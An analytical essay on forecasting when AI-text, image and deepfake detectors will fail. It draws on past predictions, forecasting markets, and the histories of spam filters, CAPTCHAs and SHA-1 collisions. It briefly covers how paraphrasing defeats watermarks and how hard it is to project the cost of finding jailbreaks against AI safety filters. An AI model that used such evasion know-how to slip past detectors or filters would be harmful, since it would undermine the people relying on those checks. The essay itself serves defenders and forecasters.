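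Pangram also predicts that watermarks will fail, but its explanation is about AI models' favourite words and sentence structures, which aren't watermarks in the usual sense. If the SynthID watermark still works in 2031, Pangram could say that it meant something else. Its forecast that more writing will mix human and AI work is easier to check. It cites a study by the marketing company Ahrefs, which found such a mixture on 71.2% of new web pages in April 2025. If this forecast comes true, detectors will have to handle more of the texts that are hardest to classify.

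### The record so far

The table counts a prediction as early if it came true after its deadline, and as not resolvable if no evidence could settle it.

| Date | Who | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2017 | Gartner | AI fakes will outpace AI's ability to detect them | 2020 | Gartner didn't define "outpace" | Not resolvable |
| Early 2019 | Lyu | Deepfakes will be undetectable to the naked eye | Early 2021 | Lyu reported this for ordinary viewers in January 2026 | Early |
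| 18 Sept 2019 | Hao Li | There will be no way to tell deepfakes from real video | Sept 2021 to Sept 2022 | Software still beat guessing in 2026 | Wrong about software, early about people |
| 20 Sept 2019 | Hao Li | Everyday people will make "perfectly real" deepfakes | March to Sept 2020 | As above | Wrong about software, early about people |
| 26 Sept 2019 | Lyu | The world is "on the cusp" of cheap, indistinguishable deepfakes | None | "Cusp" has no fixed length | Not resolvable |
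| Nov 2019 | OpenAI | Detecting AI text is a "long-term challenge" | None | No detector met OpenAI's 99.9% standard on varied text by 2026 | Right |
| Nov 2019 | OpenAI | Larger models will make detection harder | None | Newly trained detectors still caught recent models | Wrong so far about maintained detectors |
| Nov 2022 | Aaronson | A few hundred tokens can reveal a watermark, and paraphrasing can defeat it | None | Later tests found both | Right |
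| Jan 2023 | Altman | Determined people will get around detectors | None | Researchers did so repeatedly | Right |
| Jan 2023 | Altman | Watermarks could be irrelevant within months | Months after release | OpenAI had not released its text watermark by January 2025 | Not resolvable |
| 2023 | Sadasivan and colleagues | Better models could make reliable detection harder | None | AI and human text still differed greatly in 2026 | Not resolvable |
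| By Sept 2023 | OpenAI, as quoted by Schneier | Detectors don't work | None | A commercial detector did well on unedited text by August 2025 | Wrong by 2025 |
| Sept 2023 | Schneier | Detectors won't win the arms race | None | Schneier didn't say what winning means | Not resolvable |
| Jan 2026 | Lyu | Scammers will use AI-made people who respond live on video calls | End of 2026 | Not yet due | Open |
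| April 2026 | Pangram | AI text will remain detectable | April 2031 | Not yet due | Open |

Fifteen predictions are far too few to show whether forecasters in general are too pessimistic. Only three had usable deadlines. One person made two of those in the same week, and another person made the third in the same year. None of the fifteen concerns jailbreak filters.

The share of correct predictions would mean little even in a larger sample. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that it depends entirely on how hard the questions were, since anyone can correctly predict that the sun will rise. The three correct predictions were all fairly easy. OpenAI recognized that a hard problem was hard, Altman expected determined people to succeed, and Aaronson was partly describing results he already had.

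The sample is also heavily skewed toward bold forecasts, because reporters repeat them more often than modest ones. Li's reached at least five outlets within two weeks. Many of the forecasters had something to gain. Li ran a startup that made digital avatars, Pangram sells detectors, and Lyu's laboratory offers a deepfake detection tool. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that OpenAI, too, had a significant interest in the answer being "no".

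### Forecasting platforms

Some websites collect forecasts on questions with written rules, which ought to solve the problem of vague wording. On Manifold, people bet play money on an outcome, and the price serves as a probability. On Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, people enter probabilities and the site combines them.

In *Before 1 June 2024, will Facebook, WhatsApp, Messenger, or Twitter announce* (2023), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether any of those platforms would announce before that date that it was labelling posts as possibly written by AI. Labels on images, notes written by users and research alone did not count. After seven months, the organisers still had to clarify that a label counted only if the company suspected that AI wrote the text, not if it was disclosing its own use of AI. The crowd's final forecast was a 10% chance of yes. No platform seems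 to have announced such labels in time, so the crowd was probably right.

A correct "no" on that question is still weak evidence about detectors, because the answer could have been "no" even if detectors were perfect. One participant on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site gave two reasons to expect a "no": detectors were inaccurate, particularly for people writing in a second language, and platforms might not want labels because AI posts could keep users engaged.

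Metaculus' *Will these AI labs launch a mechanism to enable users to understand* asked whether five AI companies would give users a way to check whether their AI had made something before July 2024. The answer was no for all five: Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The forecasters' combined baseline score was −0.5. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates this score from p, the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, and averages it over the life of the question:

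baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

A forecast of 50% always scores 0. Giving 90% to the correct answer scores about 85, and giving it 10% scores about −232. A score of −0.5 is therefore almost the same as the forecasters would have got by answering 50%. The combined forecast had a peer score of 5.6, which compares it with the individual participants' forecasts, so combining them helped a little. OpenAI had promised in July 2023 to develop such tools for images and audio, and promises like that may have made people too hopeful.

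The tools arrived long after the deadline. EBU Spotlight reports that Google's tool reached the general public through Gemini in late 2025, and Indicator reports that OpenAI introduced a tool for checking images in May 2026. Google's SynthID was nearly a year old by the deadline, but the public didn't have access to a detector.

The Manifold question closest to this subject, *Will photo/video "AI detection" meaningfully exist in December 2028?*, originally required that someone be able to detect more than half of AI-generated photos and videos. The rule sets no limit on false positives, so a program that flagged everything would pass. In December 2025 the question's creator said that current tools already met the standard, but that the real question was whether people could trust what they saw online, and that detection used by only one platform might not count. A trader objected that these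 were different questions, since good detectors might exist without social networks using them.

The creator suggested testing whether anyone can tell which of the first 20 images or videos in a social media feed are real. If passing meant judging all 20 correctly, even a detector that was right 95% of the time would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

King's question about deepfakes has much better rules. It resolves yes if King knows of no method that keeps both misses and false positives below 15% on deepfakes he tests. The clips must be under a minute long and show people doing normal things, and each must take at most five minutes and $1,000 of computing to make. The choice of videos could still decide the result. If detectors' scores follow normal curves, BitMind's AUROC of 0.936 on recent generators corresponds to rates of about 14% for both misses and false positives, just under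 the limit. The best commercial detector on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos had an AUROC of 0.79, which on the same assumption corresponds to about 28% for both, well over the limit.

Far more people have bet on Manifold's *Instant deepfakes of anyone (doing anything) by the end of 2027?*, where the price rose from 66% in November 2024 to 72% by July 2025 and 81% by May 2026. Under the market's rules, a photo only has to look believable at a casual glance, and it still counts if forensic software can expose it. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily reflect growing pessimism about detectors.

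Only six people had traded on Manifold's market *Will AI-generated content be banned or clearly labeled*, so its price is almost meaningless as a crowd forecast.

| Question | Forecasters | Probability of yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: platforms label suspected AI text by June 2024 | 272 | 10% at close | Probably no |
| Metaculus: five labs let users check content before July 2024 | 58 | Scored about the same as 50% | No for all five |
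| Manifold: photo and video detection exists in December 2028 | 27 | 31% (Dec 2025) | Open |
| Manifold: indistinguishable deepfakes before 2030 | 70 | 68% (March 2026) | Open |
| Manifold: instant deepfake photos by the end of 2027 | 496 | 81% (May 2026) | Open |
| Manifold: a major platform bans or labels AI content by the end of 2026 | 6 | 96% | Open |

Two of these prices seem inconsistent. Traders gave a 31% chance that detection would exist in December 2028 under a loose standard, and a 32% chance (100 minus 68) that it would survive King's stricter standard until 2030. The second probability should be lower, because the standard is stricter and the period is longer. Most likely, traders on the first question were betting on whether people will trust social media, or on how the question's creator would resolve it.

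Detection gets little attention on these sites. Only one of the first 24 AI questions listed on Metaculus in June 2026 was about recognising AI content. That question, the one about the five labs, had closed two years earlier. It had attracted 58 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for a question on when the first general AI system will arrive.

### Rewriting a vague prediction

Li's forecast that there would be "no way to tell" is a good one to rewrite, because it leaves open which videos he meant, who would be judging them and how many mistakes they could make. Researchers have the same trouble with text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) asks whether detection is possible "in practice", which has no single answer until someone says whose practice. Here is a version of Li's forecast that people could bet on:

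> On 1 December 2028, will at least one detector that anyone can use or buy catch at least half of a set of new AI-generated videos while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of real ones?

The question also needs rules:

- **Fake videos.** Testers make 1,000 clips in November 2028, each under a minute long and showing a person speaking. They use the five most popular public video generators, according to a ranking that the question names in advance.
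- **Real videos.** Testers film 1,000 similar clips themselves in the same month, so nobody has to guess whether they are real. They then pass both sets through the same social network, which compresses them in the usual way.
- **Detectors.** Companies may update their detectors until 1 December but must fix their thresholds before they see the clips.
- **Evasion.** Nobody alters a clip to fool a detector.
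- **Judging.** A laboratory named in advance publishes the results by 31 January 2029. If it doesn't, the question is void.

The answer isn't obvious today. At a 1% false positive rate, BitMind's April 2026 detector caught 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, about half the share this question requires. But those videos differ from the clips described here, and companies would have two more years to improve their detectors.

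A detector is allowed to wrongly flag up to ten of 1,000 real clips. If its underlying false positive rate were exactly 1%, it would exceed that limit by chance about 42% of the time. A detector with a rate of 0.5% would nearly always stay within the limit, and one with a rate of 2% would nearly always exceed it. But if 20 companies entered detectors with a 2% rate, and the detectors' errors were independent, the chance that at least one stayed within the limit would be almost one in five. The testers should check any winner again on a second set of clips.

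The testers could use the same clips in two other inexpensive tests. They could show them to a few hundred ordinary viewers to properly test Lyu's forecast about the naked eye. They could also run the detector versions that were on sale in December 2026 on the clips, to find out how much two years of updates had improved the newer versions.

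## Failure forecasts for spam filters, CAPTCHAs and hash functions

Most predictions about AI detectors are too vague or too recent to show what kind of forecast works. Three older security tools have much longer records. Two of them are detectors: spam filters and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. The third is SHA-1, a hash function. In 2012 an engineer published estimates of what breaking SHA-1 would cost in later years, and researchers broke it in 2017.

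### Spam filters

In January 2004, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, told an audience in Davos that "two years from now, spam will be solved". CBS News' *Gates* describes the three methods he had in mind. Senders might have to solve a puzzle that only a person could solve, or their computers might have to do a calculation that takes little computing power for a few messages but too much for millions. Or recipients could charge strangers for unwanted messages, the method Gates thought would win in the long run.

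A Microsoft spokesman made a weaker prediction, that spam would fall to "a very manageable level", according to Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*. At the time, spam made up about 60% of email.

The deadline passed in January 2006, and that November Palant complained in *What Happened to the Promised Spam Solution* (2006) that the problem had got much worse. Spammers were sending from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, so blocking known senders did little. They also randomised their wording and used images to trick Bayesian filters, which estimate from a message's words how likely it is to be spam. Microsoft later put spam at 97% of all email, as Cluley noted in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*.

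But most people see only the spam that reaches their inboxes, and Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* notes that filters had arguably reduced spam's effect on users a great deal. Whether Gates was right therefore depends on what "solved" means. By the spokesman's definition, Gates may have been roughly right, although the methods he was counting on contributed little to the reduction.

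As spam volume rose, filters had to catch a larger share of it to keep inboxes as clean as before. When 60% of email is spam, there are 1.5 spam messages for every wanted one, and at 97% there are about 32. A filter that catches 99% of spam lets through 1.5 spam messages per 100 wanted ones in the first case and about 32 in the second. To let through only 1.5 in the second case, it would have to catch about 99.95%.

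Google has said for years that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. This self-reported figure means little without a false positive rate. If it is accurate and spam still made up 97% of email, about three spam messages would get through for every 100 wanted ones.

Spam filters have lasted this long because their owners constantly retrain them, and fresh examples are easy to get. A year after Gates's speech, Microsoft was running more than 100,000 "trap" accounts on Hotmail, its email service, according to InternetNews' *Gates Wants to Can Spam — Fast*. Nobody has a reason to write to these accounts, so nearly all the mail they receive is spam and needs no labelling. Users label more examples when they report messages as spam. Spammers also have to send huge numbers of similar messages to make money, so a filter can learn from the early copies and block the rest.

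Gates said he wished hackers would "do the same stuff they did last year". Hackers and spammers both keep changing their methods, so a forecast of final victory over spam was unlikely to be right. A forecast that filters would collapse would also have been wrong. A better question for 2004 would have been how many spam messages would reach an ordinary inbox in 2006 for every 100 wanted ones, with the filter updated as usual.

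### CAPTCHAs

In November 1999, the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school got 1,000. *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, uses the story to show why a website might need to tell people from programs.

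Von Ahn and colleagues (2003) defined a CAPTCHA as a test that most people pass and current programs can't. The test must also rest on an unsolved problem in AI, so that anyone who writes a program to pass it has solved that problem. They called this "win-win" because either the test keeps working or it fails and AI research gains something useful.

Von Ahn and colleagues don't give a date for when CAPTCHAs will fail, and their definitions show why they couldn't. They count an AI problem as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution would be hard to find. Cryptographers worried about a 1,024-bit key can switch to 2,048 bits and estimate how much harder an attack becomes. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that AI problems have no setting comparable to key length.

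They did have a partial substitute, which was to repeat the test. If a program passes 10% of the time, it passes twice in a row only 1% of the time. Suppose people pass with probability β and programs with probability η. To bring both kinds of error down to ε, the number of tests has to grow roughly as:

m ∝ ln(1/ε) / (β − η)²

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of tests needed, just as halving the distance between human and AI writing quadruples the amount of text a detector needs. People won't solve dozens of puzzles, so a CAPTCHA becomes impractical well before the gap closes.

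In 2014 Google reported that its software could read the hardest distorted text in reCAPTCHA, its own CAPTCHA service, with 99.8% accuracy. The same technology read house numbers in Street View photographs, so the "win-win" idea had worked as intended. Requiring several correct answers in a row no longer helped to distinguish people from programs. If people read each puzzle correctly 90% of the time, they would get five in a row right 59% of the time, compared with 99% for the software.

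Websites switched to picture puzzles that asked users to pick out objects such as traffic lights. Ten years later, Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that their program could solve all the picture puzzles in reCAPTCHA v2, while earlier attacks had solved 68% to 71%. They also found evidence that the system relied heavily on a visitor's cookies and browsing history, so the puzzle was only part of the test. Google's later version, reCAPTCHA v3, usually shows no puzzle and scores visitors on their behavior.

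That change gave up one of the original conditions set by von Ahn and colleagues, that the test's code be public and its security not depend on a secret database. A test based on behaviour works partly because attackers don't know exactly what it measures. Beating it by faking a browsing history also contributes nothing to AI, so a broken test no longer brings that benefit.

The 2003 paper was right about the important things, including that websites could replace a broken puzzle. But it would not have helped a website owner in 2004 predict whether distorted text would keep working for two more years or ten. Solving rates are a weak guide to how long a puzzle will last, because an attack that solves 70% of puzzles is already good enough for someone who can retry without penalty.

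### The price of a SHA-1 collision

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature covers the fingerprint, not the file. Someone who can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, called a collision, can get the first signed and attach the signature to the second. *Finding collisions for SHA-1* (Karpman, 2018) reports that SHA-1 became a standard in 1995 and that cryptographers had a theoretical attack by 2005. For years afterwards, nobody could afford to carry out such an attack.

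In October 2012 Jesse Walker, a researcher at Intel, estimated when people would be able to. Schneier, in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, reprinted the calculation. It goes like this:

- The best attack Walker knew of needed 2^60 SHA-1 operations.
- Each operation took about 2^14 processor cycles, making 2^74 cycles in all.
- A server with 32 cores ran about 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack needed 2^13, or 8,192, server-years.
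- Amazon rented out a server for about $350 a year, which put the total at $2.77 million.

Walker then assumed that rents would stay the same while servers doubled in speed every 18 months, following Moore's law. The cost in year t is therefore:

cost(t) = $2.77 million × 2^(−(t − 2012)/1.5)

Walker concluded that organised criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and that a university research project could afford one by 2021. The table lists the projection alongside later figures. The values for 2017 and 2020 come from putting those years into the formula.

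| Year | Walker's projection | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million | |
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 (new estimate) |
| 2017 | $275,000 | $110,000 (first collision) |
| 2018 | $173,000 | |
| 2020 | $69,000 | $11,000 (improved attack) |
| 2021 | $43,000 | |

Researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first public SHA-1 collision on 15 January 2017. ComplexDiscovery's *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger* puts its cost at $110,000 in rented computing. Walker's formula doesn't reach that price until 2019, about two years too late, but it was still much more accurate than any of the deepfake forecasts that gave a date.

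### What the projection missed

The forecast was accurate partly by luck. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) report in *The first collision for full SHA-1* that their attack took 2^63.1 operations, about 8.6 times as many as Walker had assumed. With everything else unchanged, the higher count would have raised the projected cost for 2017 to about $2.4 million.

Other errors had the opposite effect. One of Schneier's readers, Ilya Albrekht, pointed out that a recent Intel processor needed only 4.6 cycles per byte, or about 300 for a 64-byte block, while Walker had assumed more than 16,000. Correcting this cuts the $2.4 million to about $42,000. Another reader, Kevin Bowling, objected that Amazon's $350 server was roughly ten times less powerful than the one in the calculation, which raises the cost to around $420,000. Graphics processors could plausibly account for the remaining difference.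 Walker explicitly left them out, but the 2017 team used about 100 years of graphics-processor time.

The final number was off by a factor of 2.5, while two of the inputs were off by a factor of ten or more. The forecast was still worth making, because Walker had written down every input and readers could correct it within hours. Walker asked them to "fix mistakes where you find them", which nobody could have done with Gates's prediction.

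In 2015, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin broke the inner component of SHA-1 in ten days on 64 graphics processors, as they describe in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*. From this they estimated that a full collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000, according to CIO's *SHA-1 hashing algorithm could succumb to $75K attack, researchers say*. The actual cost fell within that range. Their estimate, based on a partial break shortly before the full one, was much more accurate than three years of extrapolation from Moore's law.

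The projection became less accurate after 2017 because the mathematics of the attack improved. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, Leurent and Peyrin (2020) cut the work for a collision from 2^64.7 operations to 2^61.2 on the same graphics card, which lowered the price of a collision to $11,000. Walker's formula doesn't predict that price until 2024. The paper also put the price of a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the two files can start with any text the attacker chooses, at $45,000. Faster computers, the cause given in the headline of MIT Technology Review's *Faster Computation Will Damage the Internet's Integrity* (2012), were only half of the problem. One of Schneier's readers had warned at the time that a thousandfold improvement in the attack might appear the next morning or a couple of years later.

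Cost estimates also shaped policy. CIO reports that most browsers planned to reject website certificates signed with SHA-1 after 1 January 2017, a date chosen because computing was getting cheaper. The collision came two weeks later. If the browsers had waited until Walker predicted organised criminals could afford a collision, they would have been about a year late.

### AI and cryptographic schedules

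A projection like Walker's works only while the best attack stays roughly the same, and AI has made that assumption much less safe. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the HAWK research took the model about 60 hours. Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption* reports that the AES attack was 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier human work. At Walker's rate of decline, improvements in computers would take 11 to 15 years to produce the same saving.

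Neither result affected a system in use, but a later one did. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) explained that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The two companies moved the deadline for replacing their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

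The National Security Agency's advisory didn't name the affected algorithms. It told operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic, but did not single out RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that the curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) interprets the advisory the same way and takes this as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

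The secrecy matters to forecasters nearly as much as the discovery. Walker could project the price of a SHA-1 collision because cryptographers had published the number of operations it needed. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for elliptic curves. SHA-1's users had about twelve years between the theoretical attack and the first collision. Users of these curves may have much less time, and they can't tell how long they have.

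NIST, the US standards agency, now considers it "prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate its projections because of what AI can do (NIST, 2026). According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the agency will soon publish a faster schedule for retiring the older standards. The new dates will be more cautious, but they will have the same weakness as the old ones, because nobody can predict when a model will find the next shortcut.

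The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), is more hopeful. He argues that this is a very good time for AI to get better at attacking cryptographic algorithms, because the world is already choosing new ones and people can have more confidence in those that survive. That seems right for cryptography, where an algorithm stays the same after it survives an attack. The argument applies poorly to AI detectors, since a text detector that did well in 2026 will have to classify the output of different models in 2028.

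### Which history fits which detector

| | Can people measure the cost of an attack? | Do attacks improve smoothly? | Can the defender retrain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | Partly, since sending mail has a price but new tricks don't | Fairly, through many small changes | Yes, with a constant supply of labelled examples |
| CAPTCHAs | Partly, through solving rates | No, puzzles fail when AI learns the skill | Websites can change the puzzle, until programs beat people at all of them |
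| SHA-1 | Yes, once someone publishes the attack | Computing gets cheaper smoothly, but the mathematics jumps | No, users have to replace it |

Maintained detectors of AI text are most like spam filters. Retraining has so far restored most of their accuracy after each new model, so it looks unlikely that they will either solve the problem or stop working in the next few years. The comparison is weakest on feedback. People recognise spam and report it, but a teacher who receives an undetected AI essay usually never finds out. A detection company can generate examples from each new model, but it can't collect students' real AI essays through trap accounts, as filter makers do with spam. Spam is also easier to detect because the same pitch goes to millions of people, whereas a student hands in one essay. Spam filters could stay in use through years of imperfect accuracy because their mistakes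 did much less harm than a false accusation of cheating. The spam comparison therefore fits networks of fake accounts or mass-produced journal submissions much better than it fits a classroom.

The history of CAPTCHAs is a good comparison for detectors that depend on one thing AI can't yet do, such as the blinking test for deepfakes. These work until a model learns the skill, and then a small update rarely fixes them. The comparison also applies to people's own ability to spot fakes, which no company can retrain. Image and video classifiers that learn many features at once are closer to spam filters, and BitMind's competition for new fakes partly serves the same purpose as Microsoft's trap accounts. If those classifiers keep getting less effective, platforms may do what websites did with CAPTCHAs and check the account instead of the content. A forecast about a picture detector could then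 be correct but of little use for judging whether platforms still catch fakes.

Watermarks, like encryption but unlike CAPTCHAs, have to withstand attacks developed long after they are applied. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that a program that solves today's CAPTCHAs can't undo the protection they gave last year, whereas encrypted messages may have to stay secret for decades. A watermark has to keep working for as long as people share the picture that carries it. But Walker's method needs a count of the operations an attack takes, and most watermark attacks have no useful count.

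Jailbreak filters look like the best candidates for a cost projection because testers already measure attacks in hours and dollars, but their costs are harder to project than SHA-1's. Walker estimated the cost of a known attack on a function that would never change. The cost of a jailbreak is mostly the cost of finding an unpublished attack on a filter that the company may alter next week. A forecaster can reasonably project the cost of each attempt, which should fall as computing gets cheaper, but the share of attempts that succeed can drop to almost nothing after one good update or jump after one published trick. A cost curve would therefore be most believable for a known attack on a frozen filter, and few companies that care about safety would leave a filter unchanged for long once an attack on it was known.

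## Methods for estimating when a detector will fail

Few detectors suit a cost projection like the one for SHA-1, so forecasters have to use other evidence. They can look at how well detectors did on AI models released after the detectors were trained, count how often a new model release broke a detector, or measure how long a filter has withstood attempts to break it. Each method suits some kinds of failure and is useless for others, and hardly anyone has checked forecasts made with these methods against what happened later.

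### Back-tests in release order

A back-test trains a detector only on data up to a past date and scores it on what came later. For images, Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, collected 5,000 pictures from each of 36 generators, the oldest from March 2017 and the newest from August 2024, and added 180,000 real ones. They sorted the generators by release date and divided them into nine groups of four. The test then goes like this:

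1. Train a detector on real images and on fakes from the oldest group.
2. Score it on the next group, which it has never seen.
3. Add that group to the training data, train again and move on to the group after it.

This produces eight scores on unseen generators, and their average is the main result. Before scoring, a fixed program compresses, blurs, resizes and crops the images, much as social networks and messaging apps do.

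The best detector in the original tests had an average AUROC of 0.942. Scores fell noticeably at two points, more with the group containing the first versions of Stable Diffusion and less with the early diffusion models of late 2021. *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2023), which introduced this kind of test with 14 generators, also reported a large drop when generators changed design. Image detectors therefore seem to fail in jumps, as text detectors do.

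Many published accuracy figures come from a random split. Researchers pool images from every generator, set some aside for testing and train on the rest, so the detector has already seen every generator in the test. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.993 for its standard detector on new images from generators in the training data, which is essentially what a random split tests. On the next group of generators, the AUROC was 0.946. A random fake therefore scored lower than a random real image 0.7% of the time in the first test and 5.4% in the second. A forecaster who saw only the first figure would underestimate the second error rate by a factor of more than seven, and would have no later data to show a decline.

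Researchers who study malware detectors have the same problem. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested well-known detectors on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and found that biased tests had hidden performance losses of up to 50%. Malware comes in families of near-copies, so a random split can put one variant in the training data and its relatives in the test data. Some of the 50% may instead come from tests with an unrealistic share of malware, which Kan and colleagues also corrected for.

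Future data can leak into a test in less obvious ways. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns against using the test period to set a detector's threshold or choose its final version. The second Pellegrini study has a mild form of this problem. The researchers compared many training recipes by their scores on the next group, combined the best choices and reported an AUROC of 0.974. The same recipe would probably score a little lower on generators that weren't used in the comparison. The early steps of the original benchmark also overstate performance, because its detectors build on general-purpose vision networks from 2021 or later, which nobody could have used against the fakes of 2018.

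A back-test like this doesn't show when a detector will fail, because each group contains four generators regardless of how long they took to appear. One group covers only November and December 2021, while another covers March 2019 to November 2020. A good score on the next group could therefore mean that a detector will last for weeks or for well over a year.

The protocol also retrains the detector at every step, so it measures how well a maintained detector performs between updates. To estimate how long a detector would last without updates, a tester would train it once and score it on every later group until it no longer met its required error rates. Kan and colleagues do something similar. They train on apps from 2014, test on each month from 2015 to 2018, and summarise performance over the whole period with a measure called AUT ("area under time").

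The tester should also fix the threshold in advance, because AUROC can rank detectors incorrectly. In the original AI-GenBench tests, the detector with the highest AUROC correctly classified 84.1% of images from the next group, while another with an AUROC of only 0.920 correctly classified 85.3%.

More recent results suggest that detectors age at very different rates. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares five detectors that the researchers trained on the same images. They chose the final version of each with a collection published in December 2024. The paper gives average AUROCs for all 33 generators in the test and for the 14 released after that date, from which the average for the other 19 follows:

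| Detector | 19 older generators | 14 newer generators |
|---|---|---|
| FOX | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.958 | 0.856 |
| B-Free | 0.937 | 0.888 |
| RINE | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| SPAI | 0.820 | 0.825 |

A buyer who chose between DINO-MAC and B-Free by their results on older generators would have picked the one that did worse on newer ones. SPAI didn't decline, but it was the weakest of the five throughout. FOX is the paper's own detector, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

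No back-test can include a generator that doesn't exist yet. *AIGI-26* (2026) notes that a benchmark's scores reflect only the generator versions available when it was built. AI-GenBench, for example, ends in August 2024. A change of subject matter can degrade detection as much as a new generator. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, video detectors with AUROCs between 0.676 and 0.986 on public collections averaged between 0.439 and 0.573 on fake crisis footage. No single detector was best across all the generators, so a newsroom couldn't have solved the problem by choosing the top scorer from an earlier test.

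### Failures per release

A much simpler method is to count how many new releases have broken a detector. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, detectors trained on a company's earlier models collapsed at two of 20 releases, a hazard rate of 10% per release.

Two collapses in 20 releases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. If the true rate were 31.7%, two or fewer collapses would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 1.2%, two or more would be just as unlikely.

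Suppose every release carries the same risk h, independently of the others. A detector then survives n releases with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, which falls to one half at:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h)

If h is 10%, n is 6.6, so the median detector fails at the seventh release. It fails at the second release if h is at the upper end of its interval, and at the 56th if h is at the lower end.

The next step is to convert releases into months. OpenAI released the 14 versions in the study over three years, or about one every three months. A journal also receives text from other companies' models. The three companies in the study released a total of 11 versions in roughly the year after GPT-5.

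| Pace of releases | If 31.7% of releases break a detector | If 10% do | If 1.2% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every three months | 6 months | 21 months | 14 years |
| Eleven a year | 2 months | 8 months | 5 years |

These figures apply to a detector that its owner retrains after every release, because the detectors tested had learned from all the company's earlier models. Failures of detectors that are not retrained need to be counted separately. For retrained detectors, the failure is temporary, since retraining on the new model restored most of the accuracy.

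The number of failures depends on how the detector's owner defines failure. At a 1% false positive rate, any required detection rate between 27% and 85% gives two failures. But a journal that accepted a 5% false positive rate and needed to catch only half of the AI text would count only the collapse on Muse-Glimmer as a failure. By that standard, the median detector would last until the 14th release.

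The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Three of the 20 releases were versions of GPT-5.6 that share a date, though counting them as one barely changes the estimate (two failures in 18, or 11%). A bigger problem is that some releases are probably much riskier than others. Only four of the 20 (GPT-5, Llama 4, Qwen3 and Muse-Glimmer) started a new major version or model family. Detectors collapsed on two of those four and on none of the other 16.

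Sorting the releases after seeing the results makes it easy to find a pattern that isn't there, and two out of four is compatible with any rate from 7% to 93%. Still, a forecaster in the summer of 2025 would surely have wanted to know whether OpenAI's next model was a small update to GPT-4.1 or a new generation. Failures might also cluster across companies. Models released at about the same time tend to use similar vocabulary, so a change in style at one company could soon appear at others.

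The same data allow a rough check on the method. By the end of July 2025, there had been eight releases with earlier models to learn from and no collapses. Dividing failures by releases would have put the risk at zero, but the upper limit at 95% confidence was 31%. Detectors then collapsed at two of the next 12 releases, or 17%. That was below the upper limit, but a limit so high would have given a journal little help in planning. The study also leaves out Google and Anthropic, whose models many authors use.

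### Warning signs in a new model

A forecast that assumes a constant rate uses none of the information available about a new model on its release day. For text, the most promising predictor of detector failure is how much the new model's vocabulary differs from that of its nearest predecessor.

Detection collapsed on two of the 20 models, and they were the two most distant. If this distance had nothing to do with failure, the chance of that would have been one in 190. But Nakajima and Mizuno found the pattern in data they already had, so it isn't yet a successful forecast. The relationship was also weaker between companies (a correlation of −0.74, against −0.92 within a company), and weaker still with one of the other prompts (−0.66).

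An engineer could turn the distance between a new model and its predecessors into a forecast by choosing a cut-off in advance. One possible rule is to distrust the detector whenever this distance is larger than it was for any model the detector has handled well. If someone published that rule now and applied it to every release, they would be able to tell within a few years whether it works by counting the false alarms and the detector failures it missed.

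There is only weak evidence that a generator's age predicts when an image detector will fail. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) tested detectors on 21 generators of fake faces from 2016 to 2024 and found that scores go wrong wherever the detector is bad at telling a generator's fakes from real faces, whether the generator is old or new. Biswas had designed the project around the idea that scores would become less trustworthy as generators evolved.

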